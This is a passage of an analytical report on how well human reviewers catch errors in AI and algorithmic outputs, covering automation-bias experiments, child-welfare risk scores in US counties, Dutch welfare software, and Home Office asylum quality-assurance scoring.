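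These figures give a rough estimate of how often such a tool must be right to improve accuracy overall. Across the 35 questions, a correct suggestion added 35 points and a wrong one took away 18. If a share *p* of the suggestions is correct, the expected change in accuracy is 35*p* − 18(1 − *p*), which is positive once *p* exceeds about 34%. On an easy question that 75% of caseworkers would get right alone, a correct suggestion can add at most 25 points, while a wrong one takes away about 50, so the tool must be right at least two-thirds of the time to break even.

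People who know less without the tool gain more from it. An asylum caseworker who reads the whole transcript should already know most of what the applicant said, so a summary can do little to improve accuracy and could reduce it considerably. The summary's main benefit is supposed to be speed, but chatbot suggestions did not save time in the SNAP experiment, where the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. Average accuracy also hides who gains and who loses. If the chatbot leads a caseworker to give a wrong answer instead of the right one, that client does not benefit from the better advice other clients receive.

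Caseworkers relied too little on good suggestions as well as too much on bad ones. Even when every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it the larger problem as chatbots improve. Both failures seem to have occurred because caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality.

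These results imply a catch rate of about 20%, which is slightly too low because a caseworker who rejected a wrong suggestion could still pick another wrong answer. More importantly, participants were not allowed to use outside tools, so they could not look up the rule, which is the best way to catch an error. The result therefore applies to people who have only their own knowledge to check a fluent answer against. Caseworkers who consult the policy manual should do better. About 37% of participants also failed a deliberately difficult attention check, though their accuracy was not significantly lower than that of the others.

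### Which errors people catch

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed the source table from a report and a statement that, according to the AI, emissions in a certain category and year had a certain value. Participants marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves and modelled the errors on real mistakes by language models. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with an incorrect statement.

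Participants caught 82% of errors in which the figure itself was wrong, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for counting emissions. In an asylum summary, the first kind would correspond roughly to a wrong date, the second to an injury attributed to the wrong arrest, and the third to treating a fact as unimportant when the country guidance makes it decisive.

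Not all of the missed errors show automation bias. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so nobody knows how many mistakes participants would have made alone. For one table, the suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowing an accounting rule, and only 21% of participants accepted the suggestion. The others would have got the right answer by deferring to the AI, so at least part of the problem was that they did not understand the rule.

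The experiment also tested some of the proposed causes. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they marked fewer as wrong than the other half did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, correctly cites this as a sign that extra effort discourages correction. However, these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the other half). Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

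Two other manipulations had no clear effect. Seeing three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start did not change how people treated later ones. This is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, though three examples may be too few to build trust. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy either, but the sum was small and a bonus cannot help people who do not know the rule.

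### Professionals with planted errors

Professional expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

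Doctors trained in AI are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial comparing doctors who received some erroneous recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. Using the recommendations was voluntary. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the error-free group and 14 percentage points lower in the other group. Both groups had AI advice, so the difference measures the effect of errors in that advice, although the newsletter presents it as the effect of exposure to AI.

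Other experiments found much lower rates of deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. The rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. In 29 assessments, the experts corrected a mistake of their own. Time pressure did not make them switch to a wrong judgement more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

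Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. After answering, participants saw a recommendation and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups gave rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the gap, but the comparison group took part three years earlier, and the design cannot separate training from other differences between the groups.

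In both of these studies, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The radiologists and the SNAP caseworkers saw the AI's suggestion from the start, and they deferred to it far more. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that anchoring caused it.

Under-reliance appears among professionals too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is less informative than it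 looks because it appears to include rounds in which participants already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

The most encouraging result comes from reviewing draft text. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, clinicians can usually check such notes against their memory of the consultation, and wrong words from speech recognition tend to look odd in context.

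The experiments with a known error and a clear right answer give the following range:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Error in the AI output | Correct despite the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers with the source table | Wrong figure | 82% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers with the source table | Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers with the source table | Breach of a counting rule | 31% |
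| Gosciak and colleagues | Benefits caseworkers without reference material | Wrong answer on a rule | About 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Very experienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 45.5% |

People did well when they could compare the output with a source on the same screen, but badly when they had to rely on their own judgement or knowledge of the rules. These studies do not support a single catch rate for human review.

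### How far the results apply to casework

One reason to expect less automation bias from officials is that they have a stake in the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Three that tested experts on tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence, and all four studies that found no automation bias were of this type. The radiologists are a clear exception, and the SNAP caseworkers are a partial one because their questions were unusually hard. Relevant expertise probably reduces automation bias without removing it.

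The experiments probably overstate how well reviewers would perform on real files, because their materials are simpler. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of AI diagnostic support have used static written cases or structured tasks. A participant reads a page or less and knows that everything relevant is on it. None of the experiments above gave people an AI summary of a long interview together with the full transcript and measured whether they found what the summary had left out. The Home Office's safeguard depends on that task, and there is less evidence on omissions than on other errors.

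Much of the evidence also concerns a score, a category or a single recommended answer. Generated text might be more persuasive, because confident prose can suggest more certainty than the output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a related finding that when people wrote with a chatbot's help, both the opinions in their text and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. This makes drafting tools a particular concern, since a caseworker who starts with a draft refusal may come to agree with it.

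A caseworker who knows that a mistake could send someone back to persecution may well take more care than an experiment participant earning a few pounds. But the caseworker also handles many files under time pressure, and errors in them are rarer. The experiments often included a high share of wrong outputs (12 of 40 for the radiologists, four of seven for the online workers, and up to 21 of 45 for the SNAP caseworkers), while the failure rate in the Home Office's live checks was between 15% and 22%. If people become less watchful as a tool proves reliable, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, officials could catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than participants do in the laboratory, even if they care more about the result.

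## How officials use AI output in live casework

Studies of officials at work have found that they defer to AI less than the laboratory results suggest. However, most of these studies concern risk scores, which officials can disregard more easily than a summary of the evidence.

### Child welfare teams with a risk score

American child protection agencies receive many more reports of abuse or neglect than they can investigate, so staff screen each report and either send it for investigation or take no further action. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers screen reports in meetings. The county introduced a tool that gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The tool calculates the score from 460 items in administrative records, such as the family's earlier contact with child protection services. It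 does not use the new report itself.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams would see the score. Those teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional decision before looking at the score, so the transcripts show what happened when the score and the provisional decision disagreed.

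When the score matched their decision, caseworkers noted the match and moved on. No one in any of the transcripts questioned a matching score. If the team had misjudged a case, a matching score would only have made them more confident.

Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score later left home, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score. A middling score contained information about risk, but it did not indicate which of the two available decisions to take.

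Very high and very low scores got more attention. If such a score contradicted the team's decision, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool instead of reopening the case. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking, and that it lacked context, for example that a family already had a social worker. One team took no action on a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the past concerns behind it.

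Some of these explanations were sound. For example, the tool could not account for an injury described only in the new report. Others were guesses. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training on the tool, and some admitted they had not read the training materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, a team had been about to screen out a report but acted on it after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). They also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, but this estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, a ten-point rise in the score could go with odds of investigation anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher. The transcripts are better evidence that the scores seldom changed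 anyone's mind.

The transcripts do not show what share of wrong scores the teams caught, because nobody knew which scores had misjudged the risk to the child. A team that rejected a score may have spotted a flaw in it or defended a bad decision. The study also covers one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

### Small effects in a larger county

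*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, screening teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each linking one child to one report.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more cases to a less intrusive form of assessment. They found no such effect for high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time. They suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the tool or learned to disregard it. Recorded use of the tool seemed to rise while its effects faded, so an agency cannot judge a tool's influence by how often staff open it.

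The size and even the direction of these effects are uncertain. Haim and Vaithianathan say they compared morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, but they also write that they could not tell the meetings apart in the earlier period because the timestamps were unreliable. They therefore could not check whether the morning and afternoon teams had already made different decisions. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what would be expected if the tool reduced investigations. Use of the tool was linked to fewer repeat reports in one analysis and more in another. Vaithianathan's research centre helped to develop the Douglas County tool, so she has a stake in how this kind of software is evaluated.

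In a result that fits the Colorado transcripts, investigations became more common where the colour-coded risk label on screen changed from high (orange) to very high (red), even though reports just above and below that threshold had almost the same predicted risk. Most of the other category changes had no detectable effect. Staff seem to have responded more to the extreme label than to the small difference in risk.

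Officials' own accounts also suggest that they seldom defer. Thea Snow interviewed public servants who use algorithmic decision tools, in a study summarised by The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing*. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, since people who rely too much on a tool may not realise it. Snow also identified five conditions that seemed to affect use:

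- how well officials understood the tool
- how they regarded human judgement
- whether they saw value in the tool
- whether they had a chance to modify it
- whether it matched their expectations

The last condition is a mixed blessing, because a tool that officials use only when it matches their expectations will rarely correct them.

### When the displayed scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study live cases in which they knew a risk-scoring tool had been wrong. The county's child welfare hotline had introduced the tool in August 2016. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the score's inputs, such as counts of past events. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have shown.

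The tool scored each child's risk of removal from home and of another report to the hotline on a scale from 1 to 20. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved. The fault could therefore cause the tool to apply or omit this label incorrectly.

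De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reanalysed the data with more robust methods and found that staff overrode the mistaken recommendations in most cases. When the score was too low, staff still sent the case for investigation, so they avoided errors of omission. However, the reanalysis found "a slight tendency of automation bias" in cases that needed a supervisor's approval.

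This is some of the best evidence that officials can correct a tool's errors in live work, but these staff did not need to recognise that the tool had malfunctioned. They had heard the caller's account and could open the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes the result to their access to the records, because the data systems still held the correct history when the tool counted it as zero. If staff had instead received a summary generated from the same faulty queries, they might have repeated the tool's error and concluded that the family had no history.

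The test was also fairly mild, because most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so there were few large errors to find. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, but even the correct score could misjudge the child's risk. The later studies in Colorado and the western county had no known set of faulty scores, so they can't show whether staff today would do as well.

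Officials may be more likely to resist errors in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway and colleagues of Maryland sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences but to discount mistakenly harsh ones. The hotline staff, by contrast, corrected scores that were too low. Perhaps officials are best at catching errors that would lead to the outcome they most fear, which for a hotline worker is leaving a child in danger. An asylum caseworker who worries more about wrongly granting a claim than wrongly refusing one might then miss errors that harm the applicant.

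### Targets, turnover and time to read

Access to the evidence is of little use without time to read it. Inspectors surveyed Home Office asylum caseworkers in the summer of 2025, and Tuckett published the answers of 252 of them:

| Answer | Share of caseworkers |
|---|---|
| Senior managers prioritise the quantity of output | 84% |
| Senior managers prioritise its quality | 2% |
| Senior managers prioritise both | 11% |
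| Current targets are not at the right level | 86% |
| I regularly achieve my targets | 26% |
| Two hours is not enough for a thorough interview | 77% |
| I want to leave as soon as possible or within a year | 70% |

Dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to respond, and senior managers told the inspectors that quality and quantity mattered equally. But the department's own figures also show strain among caseworkers. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 of them left, an annual rate of 42%, and they typically left after about 11 months. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target.

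Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on decision tools. No published study has measured this effect among asylum caseworkers, but the concern is reasonable because a caseworker who is behind on a target can save time by checking less.

High turnover probably weakens the check too. Caseworkers need to know which details matter in a claim before they can notice that a summary has left one out. Yet many leave within a year, and 44% of those surveyed had received no mentoring. The Home Office also recruited over 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires. More than 80% of respondents found semi-scripted interview guides helpful, especially for filling gaps in their training, but inspectors found that the scripts could lead caseworkers to stop listening to the applicant. Inexperienced staff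 might come to depend on an AI summary in a similar way.

The summary tool is meant to relieve some of the time pressure. In the pilot, it saved 23 minutes per case, or 32%, which implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without the tool and 49 minutes with it. Since caseworkers must read all the evidence whether or not they use the tool, it must save time partly by changing how they read.

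Some of these changes would be harmless, such as finding a passage faster or avoiding a second reading. But a caseworker might skim sections that the summary does not mention, which is where any omitted facts would be. The pilot measured time but not how people read, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A rough calculation suggests that caseworkers have little time to spare. Reading a 50-page transcript with 250 words a page, at 250 words a minute, takes 50 minutes. That would use up the whole 49 minutes and leave no time to compare the transcript with the summary. Many transcripts may be shorter, and some people read faster, so this does not show that caseworkers skipped pages, but a full reading and a careful comparison could easily cancel the saving. If managers raised targets to reflect the 23 minutes saved, a caseworker who kept reading as thoroughly as before would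 fall behind. There is no evidence that the Home Office has set targets in this way.

In the survey, 138 caseworkers gave an opinion on the accuracy of the AI tools they had used. Of these, 52% agreed that the information was accurate and relevant and 15% disagreed, which does not suggest blind trust in AI. Opinions on productivity were more divided, with 40% agreeing that the tools had helped and 28% disagreeing. These answers are weak evidence about the summary tool, because only six respondents had used it. They also do not show whether sceptical caseworkers checked the output more carefully.

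### Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decisions

In the same survey, 38 caseworkers (15%) said they had used "other AI tools" in interviews or decisions, meaning tools other than the department's summary and policy search tools. Tuckett did not publish which tools they named, so this figure does not measure unapproved use. It could include approved software, and it could leave out caseworkers who were reluctant to admit breaking the rules.

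The inspectors did not publish the number of letters and interviews in which staff had inappropriately used Copilot or ChatGPT. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these instances. They also said that some staff were unaware of the approved policy search tool because the Home Office had introduced it at about the same time as Copilot. The Home Office did not allow staff to use Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, for interviews or decisions.

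The inspectors did not establish why caseworkers broke the rule. High targets and little training are plausible reasons, since a chatbot can quickly produce a paragraph that a new caseworker finds hard to write. Some caseworkers may not have known about the rule.

When caseworkers use unapproved AI tools, they bypass even the limited checks the department makes on its own tools. Specialists sample the output of the summary tool, but they have no comparable sample of text that caseworkers copy from ChatGPT. The caseworker's own review may then be the only check before the letter goes out. A caseworker who has broken a rule also has a reason not to ask a colleague to check the output.

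### Avola and the cost of disagreement

Quality assurance can discourage caseworkers from correcting a tool. A possible example is Avola, software that advises caseworkers in several Dutch municipalities on whether someone is entitled to welfare benefits. Avola applies rules people wrote to reflect the law, so it does not learn from past cases or generate free text as a language model does.

Under the procedure described in the Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, Avola produces a report with its advice, an explanation of how it applied the rules, and the data that determined the result. The caseworker then makes the decision and may depart from the advice. The Leiden region's entry, the Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*, adds that a staff member always checks the advice. Neither entry mentions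 a duty to justify departures in writing or a QA check on them.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard analysis of the use of Avola in an unnamed Dutch city. The researchers interviewed and held workshops with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. They used a method from safety engineering in which analysts list the harms to prevent, map who controls each part of a system, and work out how those controls could fail.

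One participant, from a civil society organisation, pointed out that the public register did not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The paper suggests that caseworkers are "perhaps" under time pressure not to disagree with Avola, and have to write a justification that QA staff then check. None of the eight participants was a caseworker, and the study did not observe such a check. This is therefore a possible way for human review to fail, but the city may not operate this way.

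In the scenario, a government database holds out-of-date information about a claimant. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and advises that the person is not entitled to benefits. The caseworker trusts the advice because the software "implements the law", and wrongly refuses the claim. Both entries in the public register support the first step, acknowledging that incorrect information can lead to wrong advice. They also describe this as the only possible cause, on the grounds that the municipality systematically checks the rules. A caseworker who accepted that assurance would have little reason to question how Avola had applied the law.

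If caseworkers had to justify a decision only when they departed from the AI's advice, agreeing would be the easier choice. Suppose that QA staff read every departure but only 2% of the decisions that follow the advice, and that they recognise every mistake they see. A caseworker who is 90% sure that the advice is wrong would have a 10% chance of QA finding a mistake if they departed from it, but only a 1.8% chance (2% of 90%) if they followed it. A caseworker who cared only about their own record would depart from the advice only when they were more than about 98% sure that it was wrong. Most caseworkers also care about the claimant, which would lower this threshold, but the time needed to write the justification would raise it.

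Departures from the tool's recommendations are worth checking because officials can override a correct recommendation out of prejudice, and a written reason makes that easier to detect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Albright on American bail decisions, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But if QA examines departures much more closely than agreement, staff learn that disagreeing with the tool attracts attention, even if the agency tells them to use their own judgement.

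Some agencies want this effect. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that an agency could presume that every high-risk report needs investigation unless the screening team gives reasons not to investigate. They recommend this partly because it would make teams rely more on the score. Greater reliance could improve decisions if the tool is usually better than the staff, but it would also make the tool's remaining errors harder to correct. The existing approval rules are a milder version of this approach. In Allegheny County, the slight automation bias appeared in cases where staff needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score".

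The city in the Avola study had little data to judge this trade-off. Its impact assessment did not track error rates and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues warn that staff might also handle complaints one by one without looking for patterns. If so, a recurring fault could continue even if caseworkers corrected it in individual cases.

The Algorithm Register's *Benefit calculation support*, an entry for a separate rule-based tool in The Hague, justifies the tool by saying that calculating benefits by hand requires so much legal knowledge that the risk of error is too high. But it also treats the caseworker's decision as the tool's quality assurance. Caseworkers who lack the knowledge to do the calculation may still spot a wrong address or income, but they are unlikely to notice that the software has misapplied the law. The municipality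 also retests the software with each release and makes daily checks, both of which are better suited to finding such faults.

### Why officials resist some tools and follow others

The type of tool probably explains much of the difference between these findings and the laboratory results. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias has used diagnostic tasks, which have a correct answer that people could in principle find. Research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, has mostly used forecasts of what people will do. Child welfare scores are forecasts, so staff can always argue that a particular family will be an exception. If an AI summary lists an applicant's arrest in 2019, a caseworker has less room to argue and may accept it unless they check the transcript.

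Caseworkers in Douglas County criticised the score most for ignoring the new report and the family's circumstances, which gave them an obvious reason to trust their own reading. Asylum summaries also avoid this weakness, because they consist of such details. Eiermann and colleagues leave open how staff would respond to newer tools that analyse written accounts of a case. Their finding that staff seldom changed their minds therefore provides little reassurance about summaries.

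The order in which officials see the evidence may also matter, as it seemed to in the experiments. The Colorado teams had discussed the case before they saw the score, so they already had a decision to defend. A caseworker who uses a summary for orientation, as the Home Office intends, reads the tool's version of the evidence first. The Colorado caseworkers also decided as a group. Haim and Vaithianathan consider automation bias less of a concern where a team discusses every report, but asylum caseworkers normally assess the evidence alone.

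The effect of experience is less clear. Experienced officials can draw on more knowledge to challenge a tool, but Fogliato and colleagues cite studies that link experience and confidence to greater automation bias. Haim and Vaithianathan thought that less experienced staff might rely more on the score but could not test this. An agency therefore cannot assume that giving a tool only to senior staff would prevent over-reliance on it.

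Officials can reject AI output more easily in some settings than in others. A Colorado team could reject a score after a minute's discussion. Hotline staff in Allegheny County sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. Asylum caseworkers need no permission to reject a summary, but they may have to search a long transcript to find out that it is wrong, and that time counts against their targets.

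## What quality assurance of finished decisions detects

If the caseworker misses a fault in a summary, the next person who could find it is a QA reviewer, who sees the case only if it is in the sample. In asylum work, reviewers record their scores in Calibre, the Home Office's tool for assessing interviews and decisions. These scores are the main evidence on the quality of British asylum decisions.

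### How a decision gets its score

Most markers are technical specialists, who also advise the caseworkers in their unit. Senior caseworkers do some of the marking. According to ICIBI's 2021 inspection of asylum casework, the marker enters answers about the case and Calibre calculates separate scores for the casework, the process and a set of mandatory checks. The separate scores let a manager distinguish a badly reasoned decision from a sound one whose caseworker forgot a procedural step.

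The Home Office used to aim to mark 3.5% of decisions, and it exceeded that target in every quarter from July 2019 to December 2020. When it cut the target to 2%, it also began sampling 2% of interviews, which previously had no target. A decision's chance of selection fell from about 1 in 29 to 1 in 50. There was a reasonable argument for the change, since a decision is unlikely to be sound if the interviewer never asked about the central event. But the tool summarises an interview after it takes place, so marking more interviews does not help find faulty summaries.

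Markers grade each error as minor, significant or fail. According to the definitions that Tuckett reproduces, a minor error does not detract from the consideration of the claim and would not affect the outcome. A significant error is a serious weakness or omission that needs attention. A fail error, also called a critical error, affects the decision so badly that the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon". The grades determine the quality score. The last column gives the results for the 3,040 sampled decisions that Tuckett's inspectors analysed from November 2024 to October 2025:

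| Score | Rule | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Less than 20% minor errors | 1,174 (39%) |
| QS2 | 20% or more minor errors | 456 (15%) |
| QS3 | One or more significant errors | 687 (23%) |
| QS4 | One or more fail errors, outcome "probably correct" | 537 (18%) |
| QS5 | One or more fail errors, outcome "probably wrong", or a fail error on a special policy such as safeguarding, security or modern slavery | 186 (6%) |

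The 20% is presumably a share of the items marked, though the definitions do not specify this. If so, a decision marked on 20 items could have three minor errors and still score QS1, while a fourth would move it to QS2. One significant error puts a decision in QS3, however good the rest of it is.

A summary might leave out a threat, and the caseworker might then refuse the claim without considering it. A marker who notices the gap but thinks the claim would have failed anyway might call it a significant error, which gives QS3. Another might call it a fail error, and would then have to estimate what a proper assessment would have concluded to choose between QS4 and QS5. The score could therefore depend on the marker's view of evidence that nobody has yet weighed.

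Inside the Home Office, only QS1 and QS2 decisions count as satisfactory, but the public statistics use a looser standard. In February 2026 Norris told Parliament that the department had delayed publishing its latest quality data while it reviewed the method and thresholds. Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats*, a newsletter article on the figures that followed, reports that the department publicly counts QS1 to QS4 as "correct" and only QS5 as "incorrect", although it returns QS3 and QS4 decisions to the caseworker for correction. In the table, 94% of decisions were correct by the public standard, but 54% were satisfactory by the internal one. QS4 and QS5 decisions, which have errors that put the outcome in doubt by the department's own definition, made up 24%. This figure is more useful than the other two for judging the risk to applicants.

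### What regular sampling has revealed

The target is for 75% of decisions to score QS1 or QS2, and none of the main units was meeting it at the time of the 2025 inspection. Inspectors calculated the overall rate as 54%, but the Home Office's analysis for the same 12 months gave 62%, and Tuckett could not reconcile the two. Part of the gap may be because the inspectors left out entries labelled Liverpool or Solihull, where the data did not separate adults' claims from children's. The Home Office may also have used a different part-score from Calibre. EIN's *NAO analysis of asylum system finds short-term fixes have shunted problems elsewhere* says the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported a 42% rate of significant or fail errors in the year to May 2025, which would leave 58% satisfactory.

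The department fell well short of the target on all three figures. The disagreement between them matters more for evaluating AI, because analysts who can differ by eight percentage points over the same year's scores could easily miss a tool that makes a few decisions in every hundred worse.

Low scores do not mean that the marking is poor, since lax marking would be more likely to produce high scores. Markers find serious faults in nearly half of the decisions they read, so they are clearly not approving everything. This is consistent with Norris's statement to Parliament in January 2026 that asylum decisions undergo "stringent quality checks".

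The scores also show a trend that individual complaints could not have established. In 2019 and 2020, the share of decisions scoring in the top two grades reached 75% in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. It was 45% in the year to March 2024, after the Home Office had rushed to clear its backlog with hundreds of new recruits. It then rose to 51% in the year to March 2025 and 54% in the year to October 2025, although these two periods overlap by five months. Caseworkers had complained for years that managers put quantity first, and managers had replied that quality mattered equally. Regular sampling gave inspectors and auditors evidence that quality had fallen.

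An audit by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, found similar weaknesses in interviews. For *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), UNHCR observed interviews, examined files and spoke to staff in late 2024 and early 2025. According to EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*, the full basis of the claim was still unclear after 19 of 60 interviews. In 27, the interviewer left doubts about credibility unresolved, and in 17 of those cases the Home Office decided the claim without a further interview. Internal Calibre markers judged 42% of sampled interviews unsatisfactory in the year to March 2025. UNHCR used different criteria, so the figures are not directly comparable, but both reviews found problems in a large minority of interviews.

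A more targeted check produced a much worse result. In August and September 2025 the Chief Casework Team, a central team in the asylum directorate, sampled 47 of 348 grants from across the decision-making units. It found too little evidence to make a decision in 37 of them (79%), and Tuckett concluded that these grants were "likely to be incorrect". He does not explain where the 348 cases came from. If the team had already identified them as suspect, the result cannot be applied to grants in general. Some of the 37 applicants may also have been refugees, because a better interview might have supplied the missing evidence.

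The contrast with the 6% of decisions in QS5 is still striking. The central team may have been stricter than the units' own markers, or it may have looked at weaker cases. Routine markers might also have put some of the same grants in QS4 because they assumed that a grant with too little evidence was probably right. Whatever the reason, 6% is not a reliable upper limit on the share of wrong decisions.

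Markers also can't assess reasoning they can't find. Inspectors examined 102 case files and found 11 decided under a streamlined process, many of them without a note explaining the grant. The Home Office replied that it had recorded the reasons elsewhere in its caseworking system, and that it stopped using the process for adults in August 2025. Refusal letters have to give reasons the applicant can contest, so they usually contain more reasoning for a marker to assess.

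### How reliable the markers are

The Home Office checks its markers through "first-line secondary assurance", where "first-line" means that the decision-making units do the checking themselves. Every two months, senior caseworkers are supposed to assess the technical specialists' work. Tuckett reports that only 38% of these assessments on decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, and calls this a cause for concern.

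It is unclear whether the 38% rated satisfactory were asylum decisions or technical specialists' marking of those decisions. Tuckett's account of the check implies that they were the marking. If so, senior caseworkers found fault with 62% of the marking they examined, and the main quality figures would be very unreliable. But the annex to his report gives the same result (98 of 258) on a scale from QS1 to QS5, with labels such as "unsatisfactory but outcome correct". Those labels fit a decision much better than the marking of one. If the 38% were decisions, senior caseworkers re-marked 258 decisions and found 98 satisfactory.

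If the second reading is right and the 258 decisions resembled the routine sample, senior caseworkers were considerably stricter than technical specialists, who found 54% of decisions satisfactory. The inspection does not establish that the samples were alike, and senior caseworkers might have concentrated on difficult cases or on specialists whose work worried them. Tuckett also describes the results for both decisions and interviews as improvements, but the annex shows the interview figure falling from 46% to 45%.

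Neither reading shows how often two people marking the same decision give it the same score, which would be the most useful figure. Without it, nobody can distinguish a change in the quality of decisions from a change in how strictly they are marked. Caseworkers told ICIBI's inspectors in 2021 that one specialist might approve a decision that another considered wrong. In the 2025 inspection, caseworkers again described specialists' feedback as inconsistent.

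In July 2025, the Home Office's assurance team rated the units' quality checks as "limited", and later revised this to "moderate", without taking the quality scores into account.

### What a marker can see of a tool error

Markers, like caseworkers, can find a false statement more easily than an omission. If a refusal letter gives the wrong year for an arrest, a marker who checks the date against the transcript will find the mistake, even if the letter is clear, consistent and well reasoned.

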